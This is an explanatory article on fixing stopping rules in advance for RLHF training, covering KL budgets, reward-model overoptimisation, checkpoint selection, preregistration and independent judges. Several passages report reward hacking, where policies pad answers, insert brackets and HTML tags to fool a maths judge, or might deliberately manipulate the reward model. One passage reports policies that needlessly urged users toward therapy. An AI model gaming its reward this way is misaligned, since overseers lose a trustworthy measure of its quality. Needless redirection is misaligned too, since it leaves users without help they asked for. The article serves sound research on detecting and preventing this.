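# Stopping rules fixed in advance for reinforcement learning from human feedback

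## What does it mean to decide in advance when training on human feedback will stop?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It is part of post-training, the stages that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. The method became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

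During RLHF, the model learns from an automated imitation of human judgement, because asking people to judge every practice answer would be too slow. The imitation is imperfect, and if training goes on long enough, the score it gives can keep rising while the answers get worse. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop, and a stopping rule fixed in advance puts that decision in writing before the run starts and any results are known.

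### The training procedure

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in three steps, with summarizing Reddit posts as the task.

1. **Collect comparisons.** Labellers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 such judgements.
2. **Fit a reward model.** The researchers took a language model, gave it a single number as its output, and trained it so that the summary the labeller had preferred received the higher number.
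3. **Optimise the policy.** The policy is the language model in training. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the steps differently. His first step is to train a model to follow instructions, and his second covers both the comparisons and the reward model. The procedure is the same, since Stiennon and colleagues also began with a model that had already learned to summarise from examples. Labellers preferred the summaries of their smaller RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned from examples alone. The training also took a lot of compute, roughly 320 GPU-days for the larger policy.

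In the third step, the policy gets its reward from the reward model rather than the labellers, and training raises this proxy reward. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same book, that even a nearly perfect reward model at best correlates with how useful the answers are in practice.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers customers' questions, and that training changes only whether the answer closes with an offer of further help. The starting model makes the offer in 50% of its answers. The reward model, fitted to the judgements of labellers who somewhat preferred answers with the offer, gives one point to an answer that has it and none to an answer that lacks it, so the average proxy reward is 0.5. Partway through training, the policy makes the offer 60% of the time, and the engineers save a copy of it, called a checkpoint. Later the policy makes the offer 70% of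 the time and the average proxy reward reaches 0.7, but the proxy reward doesn't measure whether customers are better off.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy's outputs have moved. For each possible output one takes the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, multiplies it by the new probability, and adds up the results. Between the starting model and the later policy this gives

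0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Between the checkpoint and the later policy the same sum gives about 0.022. (The two sums come from an exercise in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), where they concern a robot's obstacle detector.) Real answers are long and the policy chooses among many thousands of words at each position, so the distances are much larger: one heavily optimised policy in the summarisation work reached a KL divergence of 250.

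Most RLHF runs already contain a brake that uses this quantity. Stiennon and colleagues rewarded a summary *y* of a post *x* with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β a number that sets how hard the brake pulls. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it discourages outputs unlike anything the reward model saw in its own training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a similar penalty on every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. A penalty of this kind changes where the policy goes. It does not end the run, and a stopping rule is still necessary.

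### The parts of a stopping rule

A usable stopping rule has six parts. If one is missing, somebody will have to decide it during the run, when they can already see results. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for RLHF jobs on shared computing clusters that specifies five of the six.

| Part | What it settles | The choice in EvalStop |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The quantity to measure | Score on an evaluation kept out of training |
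| Threshold | The value that counts as bad | Any fall below the previous check |
| Schedule of checks | When to measure | After every 15% of the run |
| Patience | How many bad checks in a row trigger the rule | Two |
| Action | What then happens | End the run, free the processors, keep the best checkpoint |
| Power to overrule | Who may set the halt aside, and how | Not specified |

With the missing part added, a complete rule fits into two sentences:

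> The team scores the policy on the held-out evaluation after every 15% of the planned run. If the score drops at two checks in a row, the team ends the run and keeps the best checkpoint. Only the head of evaluation may override the halt, by writing a dated note with the reasons before training resumes.

A stopping rule's check spacing and patience matter as much as the choice of signal. Zhang and colleagues tested their rule in a simulator with 200 jobs. It halted 93 of them with a patience of two, but only two with a patience of four. Most of the difference comes from how long the rule must wait before halting. With checks 15% of the run apart, a patience of two means that the halt comes at least 30% of the run after the best check, and a patience of four makes that 60%. The simulated policies that went bad did so from 55% to 75% of the way through, so training usually ended before the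 more patient rule could act. Because the training curves were synthetic, these counts cannot guide a real project, but the dependence on spacing and patience would hold anywhere.

The signal can also be wrong from the start. When the InstructGPT researchers trained on example answers, before any reinforcement learning, the loss on held-out data began to worsen after one pass through the data, yet further passes improved both the reward model's scores and the ratings that people gave. A rule tied to that loss would have ended the stage too early. Four kinds of signal are the main candidates for RLHF itself:

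- **Distance:** the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model.
- **Independent measure:** a score from people, a benchmark or another scorer that training does not directly raise.
- **Disagreement:** the spread of the scores that several reward models, known together as an ensemble, give to the same answer.
- **Violations:** the number of outputs that break a rule stated beforehand, as judged by a named detector.

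Distance takes the least compute to measure of these, and Lambert reports that researchers follow it closely because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. So far, researchers have used ensembles mostly to improve the reward itself, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

People who write stopping rules are most likely to forget to say who can overrule them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered tests of language models, reports that a check on one model's "thinking" switch stopped a run. The researchers waived the rule once, for that stage only, let the check keep recording its failures, and listed the waiver among the exceptions to their plan. This was a test run, not RLHF, but a check can also stop training for a reason that the people who wrote it think is harmless. If the rule doesn't name someone who can waive it,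 people may quietly switch it off.

### Four practices under one name

Machine-learning researchers use the phrase "early stopping" for several different things, and much confusion about stopping rules comes from this.

Stopping can mean **ending the whole run**, as EvalStop does, so that no later policy is produced. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also ends the run, provably before the true reward falls, though in small artificial environments and not in language models. The simplest version is a fixed limit on the number of steps. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, includes a 90-step stage that ended when it reached its limit, while the reward was still climbing. That reward came from checkable conditions and a language-model judge, so the stage was related to RLHF but not strictly an example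 of it. A step limit is fixed in advance, but it doesn't depend on how the policy has changed.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) define checkpoint selection as deciding which checkpoint to keep from a completed run. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in an RLHF experiment at Google DeepMind with simulated human feedback. They store every 160th version of the policy and keep the one with the highest win rate on a test set. Checkpoint selection differs from a stopping rule, which determines when training ends, though both can deliver the same checkpoint from the middle of a run. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes both under the heading of checkpoint selection. The researchers compared checkpoints saved every 200 steps and also stopped training when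 the win rate fell. A rule can also combine the two, as EvalStop does by halting a job and then keeping the best checkpoint.

Unlike a stopping rule fixed in advance, checkpoint selection happens after the whole training curve is known, the computing time has been used, and any harmful later policy already exists. It can also overstate the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. In its coding stage, Rufus-Air carried forward step 33, where a programming benchmark peaked at 75.9%, and reported that same 75.9% as the stage's result. Chang and colleagues warn that choosing and evaluating on the same items can inflate the apparent gain. They chose checkpoints on one set of questions and tested them on another, across 60 runs of ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics. Picking the checkpoint with the most correct answers beat keeping the last one by 0.01 percentage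 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35, and picking by validation loss did worse than keeping the last. These were not RLHF runs, where the late decline can be far steeper, and Asghari and colleagues mention returning to an earlier checkpoint as a remedy when a policy "tanks".

**Cutting short a single policy update.** Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues used, gathers a batch of outputs, takes several small steps on it, and then gathers a new batch. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of teaching material, uses "early stopping" to mean skipping the remaining steps on a batch once the new policy has moved too far from the one that produced the batch. The usual limit is a KL divergence of 0.01 or 0.05. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the term this way, and prints code for an update "with KL early stopping" that breaks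 off above 0.03. Training then continues with the next batch. In the example of the help offer, a single update from 60% to 70% would move the policy by 0.022 nats, which is above the stricter of OpenAI's limits and below the looser one. The check doesn't use the 0.082 nats that separate the policy from the starting model, so many permitted updates can add up to a very large change. A mention of KL early stopping in a configuration file is therefore not evidence that any rule will end the training run.

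**Pausing for human review** means that training stops while people look at the evidence and decide whether to end the run or let it resume. Published examples from RLHF are hard to find. The nearest is in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of language models that pass their input repeatedly through the same layers. The study could go on to its next phase only if a new method beat the strongest existing one by at least 0.02. Neither candidate did. Code frozen beforehand computed the decision to stop, and a reviewer confirmed it.

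A stopping rule for RLHF determines when a run pauses or ends. Checkpoint selection can happen after a run halts, and limits on individual updates can apply throughout it, but neither determines whether training should continue.

### What preregistration adds

Preregistration means recording a study's plan and expected findings before starting it. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers enter their plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework, which timestamps it, and then follow it as closely as they can. They may depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why. On one standard form, they state how many observations they will collect, or what will determine the number. This is meant to prevent optional stopping, which is collecting data until the results look right. Researchers could abuse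 the number of training steps in an RLHF run in the same way, by training until the results look right.

Someone who keeps a stopping rule only in their head can change it without noticing. A configuration file is better because the software will apply the rule exactly, but an engineer can still raise the threshold in the middle of a run and leave no record of the old value. The file will also seldom explain why the threshold was chosen or who may overrule it. Version control keeps a dated history of changes, so colleagues with access can compare the original rule with the one the team applied. Preregistration lets outsiders make the same comparison.

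Researchers can fix a plan in advance without posting it on a public website. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* fixed a later protocol with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change the string. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for evidence, kept its plan in a document that allowed only additions, and froze each amendment before the runs it governed. Its stop rule was to withdraw a claim, rather than end a training run, if the main hypothesis failed in two of three models. The rule never triggered, but readers can see what would have counted as failure. None of these studies involved RLHF.

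A registered stopping rule does not stop training by itself, so a team also needs to set it in the configuration file. Registration can, however, keep the team from reversing a stop it comes to doubt. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* reports that, after the gate stopped the study, a second look at the same data showed that the outcome had depended on the procedure for selecting settings. The proposed method trailed the existing one by 0.024 under the registered procedure but led by 0.053 under another procedure applied equally to both. The researchers left the halt in place, labelled the new analysis exploratory, and registered a separate study with a single decisive test on data they had kept sealed.

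## Why does quality fall if training continues, and can the turning point be calculated beforehand?

To set a sensible threshold in a stopping rule, a team needs some idea of where quality will begin to fall. Ideally, it would calculate this point before the run from known quantities, such as the size of the reward model and the number of human comparisons used to train it. Researchers have found formulas that closely fit the rise and fall of quality, but forecasting with them is much harder because a small error in the inputs can greatly shift the predicted turning point.

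### A measured turning point

The foundational study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements to track quality through a whole training run would cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, labelling the one it scored higher as better. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The gold model gave no reward during this training, so the researchers could use its scores to check whether the policy's answers were really improving.

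The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons both made the fall milder, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in best-of-n sampling, where the policy isn't trained. The model writes n answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. One of their questions was a riddle about something that is full of holes but holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But results for single questions are erratic. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The smooth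 rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, so a check during training must also average over many questions.

### Why more optimisation makes answers worse

Random error in the reward model is part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Suppose that an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high scores then means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

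Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is really one point better. Under these assumptions the policy improves by less than its score suggests, but it never gets worse. The gold scores did get worse, so something else must have happened.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer is always the better one in that data, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then learns to write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps the reader.

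*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from a related kind of training, in which a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained without any penalty to hold it back, went from solving 37.5% of the test problems to solving 1.9%. A smaller model filled its answers with extra brackets and new HTML tags, and the judge gave them high marks.

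The harder an optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find answers that the scorer rates too highly. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured actions that the scorer had rated too highly as the number of candidates grew. Picking candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

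How much harm this does depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same simple model of quality plus error. The effect is weak if errors are normally distributed. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality, which makes huge errors more common, then a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring answers.

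*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) applies this distinction to KL divergence. Keeping the KL divergence small guarantees a good outcome if the errors are independent of quality and very large ones are extremely rare, but not if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model produces one particular worthless output once in ten billion answers, and the reward model overrates this output by 1,000 points. A policy that produces it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats from the starting model. Its average proxy reward is nevertheless 10 points higher, and its answers are no better. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) also explains why a policy can have a high proxy reward and a low real one at a moderate KL divergence.

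The proxy reward does not show when quality starts to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that quality may begin to decline before the proxy stops improving, so a team that waits for the proxy reward to level off may stop too late.

### Calculating the peak

Gao and colleagues found that a short formula describes the gold reward in reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, then

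R = d (a − b log d),

where log is the natural logarithm and the starting model's average score counts as zero. Roughly speaking, a stands for how much the policy gains from the reward model and b for how strongly overoptimisation pulls the gains back down. The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero:

a − b log d − b = 0, which gives d* = exp(a/b − 1).

At that point a − b log d* equals b, so the height of the peak is b d*.

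With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.3, d* is exp(2.33), or about 10.3. The KL divergence at the peak is d* squared, about 106 nats, and the gold reward there is about 3.09. The next table shows what happens if a team estimates a correctly but misjudges b by 10%.

| The team's estimate of b | KL divergence at the stop | Gold reward at the stop | Loss compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
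| 0.33 | 58 nats | 2.98 | 4% |
| 0.30 (correct) | 106 nats | 3.09 | None |
| 0.27 | 223 nats | 2.82 | 9% |

An error of 10% in b thus roughly halves or doubles the KL divergence at which the run ends. Quality falls much less, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping too late by a given factor loses more than stopping too early by the same factor. If x is the team's d divided by the correct d*, the team gets a share x(1 − log x) of the peak reward. Stopping at a quarter of the right KL divergence loses 15% of the gain, and stopping at four times the right value loses 39%. At about 7.4 times the right value, the whole gain is gone. A team that is unsure of b should therefore aim to stop early, unless it reshapes the reward to reduce the loss from stopping late.

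The errors look smaller when measured in training steps. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the peak comes at step 1,000, the stop at 58 nats comes near step 740 and the stop at 223 nats near step 1,450.

The team still has to find a and b before the run. In the experiments, a hardly changed as the proxy reward model grew and b fell smoothly, so runs with small reward models could predict the peak for a larger one. But those runs need gold scores, which in a real project would have to come from people. The formula also fits badly near the start of training, where it gives the curve an infinite slope and where a team would take its first measurements.

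Another difficulty is that more than one formula fits the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested methods that learn directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well.

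This matters because curves that fit the same measurements can peak at different points. Suppose a team has measured the gold reward at 4 and 25 nats on the illustrative curve, which peaks at 106 nats. A curve of the form R = d(a − bd), with different values of a and b, passes exactly through both measurements but peaks at 28 nats. If the team stopped training there, it would miss 14% of the possible gain. More measurements would help distinguish the curves, but the most useful ones are near or past the peak.

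Gao and colleagues chose the quadratic form for best-of-n sampling using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning after trying several on the curves they already had, so its good fit is weaker evidence that it can forecast. They also warn that it may fail once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The largest policy they tested had 6 billion parameters.

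A calculated peak also applies to only one reward model. If the team collects new comparisons on the current policy's answers and fits a new reward model to them, it can measure the distance d from zero again. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds allow k times the distance and k times the gain, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up across rounds. They expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds. Teams can also try to use pilot runs to forecast when reward hacking will begin, which requires counting violations.

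### Limits on the KL divergence

The simplest stopping rule that follows from this work is a KL budget, which ends the run when the KL divergence reaches a set number of nats. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual KL penalty. With a heavier penalty, the policy stopped drifting sooner and the gold score settled earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. If a penalised run settles at 60 nats, its answers are about as good as those of an unpenalised run passing 60 nats. In this sense the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

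Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and others have reported something different. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, although the policy may need more steps to reach that divergence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared the penalty with early stopping guided by a detector of reward hacking, using Llama2-7B. Early stopping gave better win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. The penalty had held the policy back throughout training, even while it was still improving.

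According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks in which a fixed rule checks the answer. Without the penalty, preventing a fall in quality depends more on the stopping rule.

A KL limit that suits one optimiser can be useless for another. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10. Reaching 106 nats would require a 47-digit n. KL divergence grows much faster in reinforcement learning because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. A limit of 10 nats would permit extremely heavy best-of-n selection but might end a reinforcement learning run before the answers had improved much. Gao and colleagues add that a policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and that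 a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

Even within reinforcement learning, a change of method can alter how quality rises and falls. Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy at regular intervals. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, a policy with 1 billion parameters then beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% with the ordinary penalty. No weight of the ordinary penalty matched the gold scores achieved with resets. A limit tuned on the ordinary method would therefore be of little use in deciding when to stop the new one.

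The effect of policy size is also unclear. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues found that a policy with 1 billion parameters showed overoptimisation almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger policies peaked earlier in some of their runs. The policies learned to write stories, and a language model compared pairs of new stories during training. When this judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and the one with 4 billion around step 320. The smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded 460 steps.

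Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found no consistent order by policy size when they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained without collapse at KL divergences where a policy with 2.8 billion severely overoptimised. Çağatan and Akgün call KL budgets "inherently model-dependent", though they ran each setting only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The four groups used different training methods, which may explain part of their disagreement. Even so, a team that borrows a KL limit from a policy of another size needs to test it again.

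A tight limit can also be wrong. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the restraint on their policy step by step, its best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on a scale like the one used for chess players. They found no safe threshold for KL divergence. Their gold ratings also call for some caution, because few readers would give top marks to stories that repeat the same opening, yet in one run 94% of the stories from the top-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

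*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the growth of the KL divergence rather than its total. In a search for good training settings, a trial ends if the KL divergence increases by more than a set proportion at each of several steps in a row. This rule catches unstable training, but it would not stop a policy that drifts slowly and steadily past its best point.

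### How the budget should grow with the data

A reward model fitted to more human comparisons should be safe to optimise against for longer. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much longer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

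The formula combines two upper bounds, one of which is set by the KL budget. Picking the best of N random answers uses roughly log N nats of that budget. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A budget of K nats therefore limits the gain to about σ√(2K).

The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. Even perfect learning from the comparisons could do no better than find the best of those 2M answers. Only a fraction p of them will suit any particular question, so the ceiling is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

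The budget K should therefore grow in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With a smaller budget the team wastes some of its data, and with a larger one it risks optimising against the reward model's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more, and ten times as many justify 2.3. The theory doesn't give a team its actual budget in nats, since nobody knows p for a real dataset. It also bounds how much a policy can gain, but doesn't predict how steeply quality falls if training goes too far.

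*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general argument for such limits. It proves that a proxy with very little information about the true reward can be useful if the agent optimising it has limited capabilities. For a sufficiently capable agent, the theory predicts catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information.

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They fitted the proxies to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N selection reached on 128 new questions, with up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself.

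However, plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy. The results are therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They also concern the height of the peak, whereas the advice on how to set K comes from the theory.

Aouad and colleagues also tried policy tilting, an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which they gave more weight to answers with high proxy scores. The results were similar. Because they reweighted a fixed pool of 8,192 answers, the KL divergence could not exceed about 9 nats. Neither test involved updating a policy step by step, as RLHF does, and the researchers leave that to future work. Until someone tests this, a team can use the formula to judge how a budget that worked before should change with more data,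 but not to set its first budget.

A team can calculate the turning point for methods that select among finished answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the expected true reward under these methods has at most one peak, and provides an algorithm that finds it. The algorithm needs a sample of true rewards for a one-time calibration.

### A stopping point that holds in the worst case

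The rule from Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper limit on how much the proxy reward and the true reward differ, expressed as an angle. It does not require a fitted curve.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. Two reward functions at an angle of zero rank all policies in the same order, and the larger the angle, the more their rankings can differ.

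At first, training moves the point straight along the direction of the proxy reward. This also improves the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face and can go no further in that direction, so it slides along the face. The proxy reward still rises, but by less per unit of distance, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. Each further face bends the path again and makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

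The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (size of the proxy reward),

where θ is the largest angle that the team thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The size counts only the part of the reward that a change of policy can affect.

The sine comes from a worst case. If the next move makes an angle φ with the proxy reward, the proxy gain per unit of distance is cos(φ) times the size of that reward. At worst, the true reward points a further θ away from the move, so the angle between them is φ + θ. The move lowers the true reward if this angle exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos(φ) is less than sin(θ).

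For example, let both rewards have size 1 and let θ be 30 degrees, so the threshold is 0.5. The table shows three updates, with the worst case calculated separately for each.

| Update | Distance moved | Proxy gain | Gain per unit | Worst-case change in true reward | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.56 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.70 | +0.15 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.06 | Stop and keep the policy from update 2 |

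The proxy reward was still rising at the third update, so a team that watched only the proxy would have continued training. Stopping avoids a possible loss of 0.06 in the true reward, but it also gives up a gain of as much as 0.40 if the true reward in fact increases in the direction of the third update.

An implementation of the rule should use the inequality in the paper's Corollary 1, which matches the one given here. The pseudocode appears to reverse it, so training would continue exactly when it should stop.

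Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule often stopped training much too early, which lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Stopping this early makes much more sense when a fall in the true reward would be dangerous than when it would only be disappointing.

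The guarantee also depends on θ. If the team sets it too high, the rule still prevents a fall but ends the run sooner than necessary, and if it is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. In the example, a team that believed the angle to be at most 20 degrees would have used a threshold of 0.34 and allowed the third update.

No one has shown that the rule works for a language model. For a language model, a situation is the whole text so far and an action is the next token, so there are far too many frequencies to list. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating them from samples, but expect this to take a lot of computation and give noisy results. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also prepares for the worst true reward compatible with the proxy, and it trains a separate model to estimate how the frequencies of two policies compare.

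The angle θ is harder to estimate. A reader of Karwowski and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. Optimising a proxy that was nearly right everywhere would do little harm, but real proxies stop being even roughly right once the policy produces answers unlike those they were trained on. The theorem still holds for any θ that is large enough, but the objection shows how a team could choose one that is too small. Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the experts see only ordinary answers, on which the reward model does well, the angle will look small. To avoid this, they would also have to judge answers from policies that have already trained for too long.

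## What can an independent measure of quality show?

A team can't reliably calculate beforehand where quality will peak, so it has to measure quality during the run. It can't use the proxy reward for this and needs a second score. That score helps only if it doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

### What makes a measure independent

A measure of quality can use different data from the reward model, be built on a different language model, and have no influence on training. If it never used the reward model's comparisons, it may not learn their quirks, such as a preference for long answers. Using a different language model also matters because two measures built from the same one can share blind spots.

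The third condition is the easiest to violate. If a team adds the second score to the reward, the policy learns to raise that score too, and the score no longer works as a check. The same thing happens more slowly if the team adjusts its settings over dozens of runs until the second score looks good.

Four measures are the usual candidates, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Measure | Cost of a check | What it shares with the reward model |
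|---|---|---|
| A reward model fitted to held-out comparisons | Very low | The labellers, their instructions and usually the underlying model |
| A benchmark with known answers | Low | Very little, but it may not test what people care about |
| A judge model, meaning a language model that grades answers | Moderate | Often many of the same errors, even if another company made it |
| Fresh human comparisons | High, and slow | Only the weaknesses of human judgement |

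More independent measures of quality usually cost more, but benchmarks are an exception. Their answers don't depend on the labellers, yet scores on a general benchmark may barely change while a policy is exploiting its judge.

### A second reward model

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried the least demanding of these measures early on, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They divided their human comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other only to audit those policies.

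The reward model used in training and the independent measure gave closely matching scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples the scores diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher one. The scores eventually diverged at every model size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, though larger reward models were more robust.

A gap between the proxy reward and the auditing score shows that the proxy reward overstates the improvement. The answers may still be getting better, since the auditing score may be rising too, only more slowly. A rule that stops training when the gap reaches a certain size can therefore end a run that is still improving. A fall in the auditing score is better evidence that training has gone too far.

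The audit also uses comparisons that could have improved the reward model. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, setting aside half of the comparisons lowers the justified KL budget by only about 0.7 nats, a small loss if the dataset is large. A small dataset may not be worth splitting, because each half could fall below the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed.

Bai and colleagues warn that both reward models may fail in the same way. An earlier stage of their project shows how this could happen. Many policies answered any remotely sensitive question by urging the user to seek therapy or professional help. The workers who collected the data on harmful requests had chosen the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained little about what a good reply looks like. A second reward model trained on the other half of that data would have had the same gap.

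### Judge models

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest examples of an outside judge revealing a turning point. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the reward by grading each answer against a list of criteria, so the method was related to RLHF but used no human comparisons. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which was affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

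On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is always too strict or too lenient moves the whole curve up or down, but cannot make it fall while the other curve rises. The direction of an independent score is therefore more reliable than its level, though the direction can still mislead if the judge's errors change as the policy changes.

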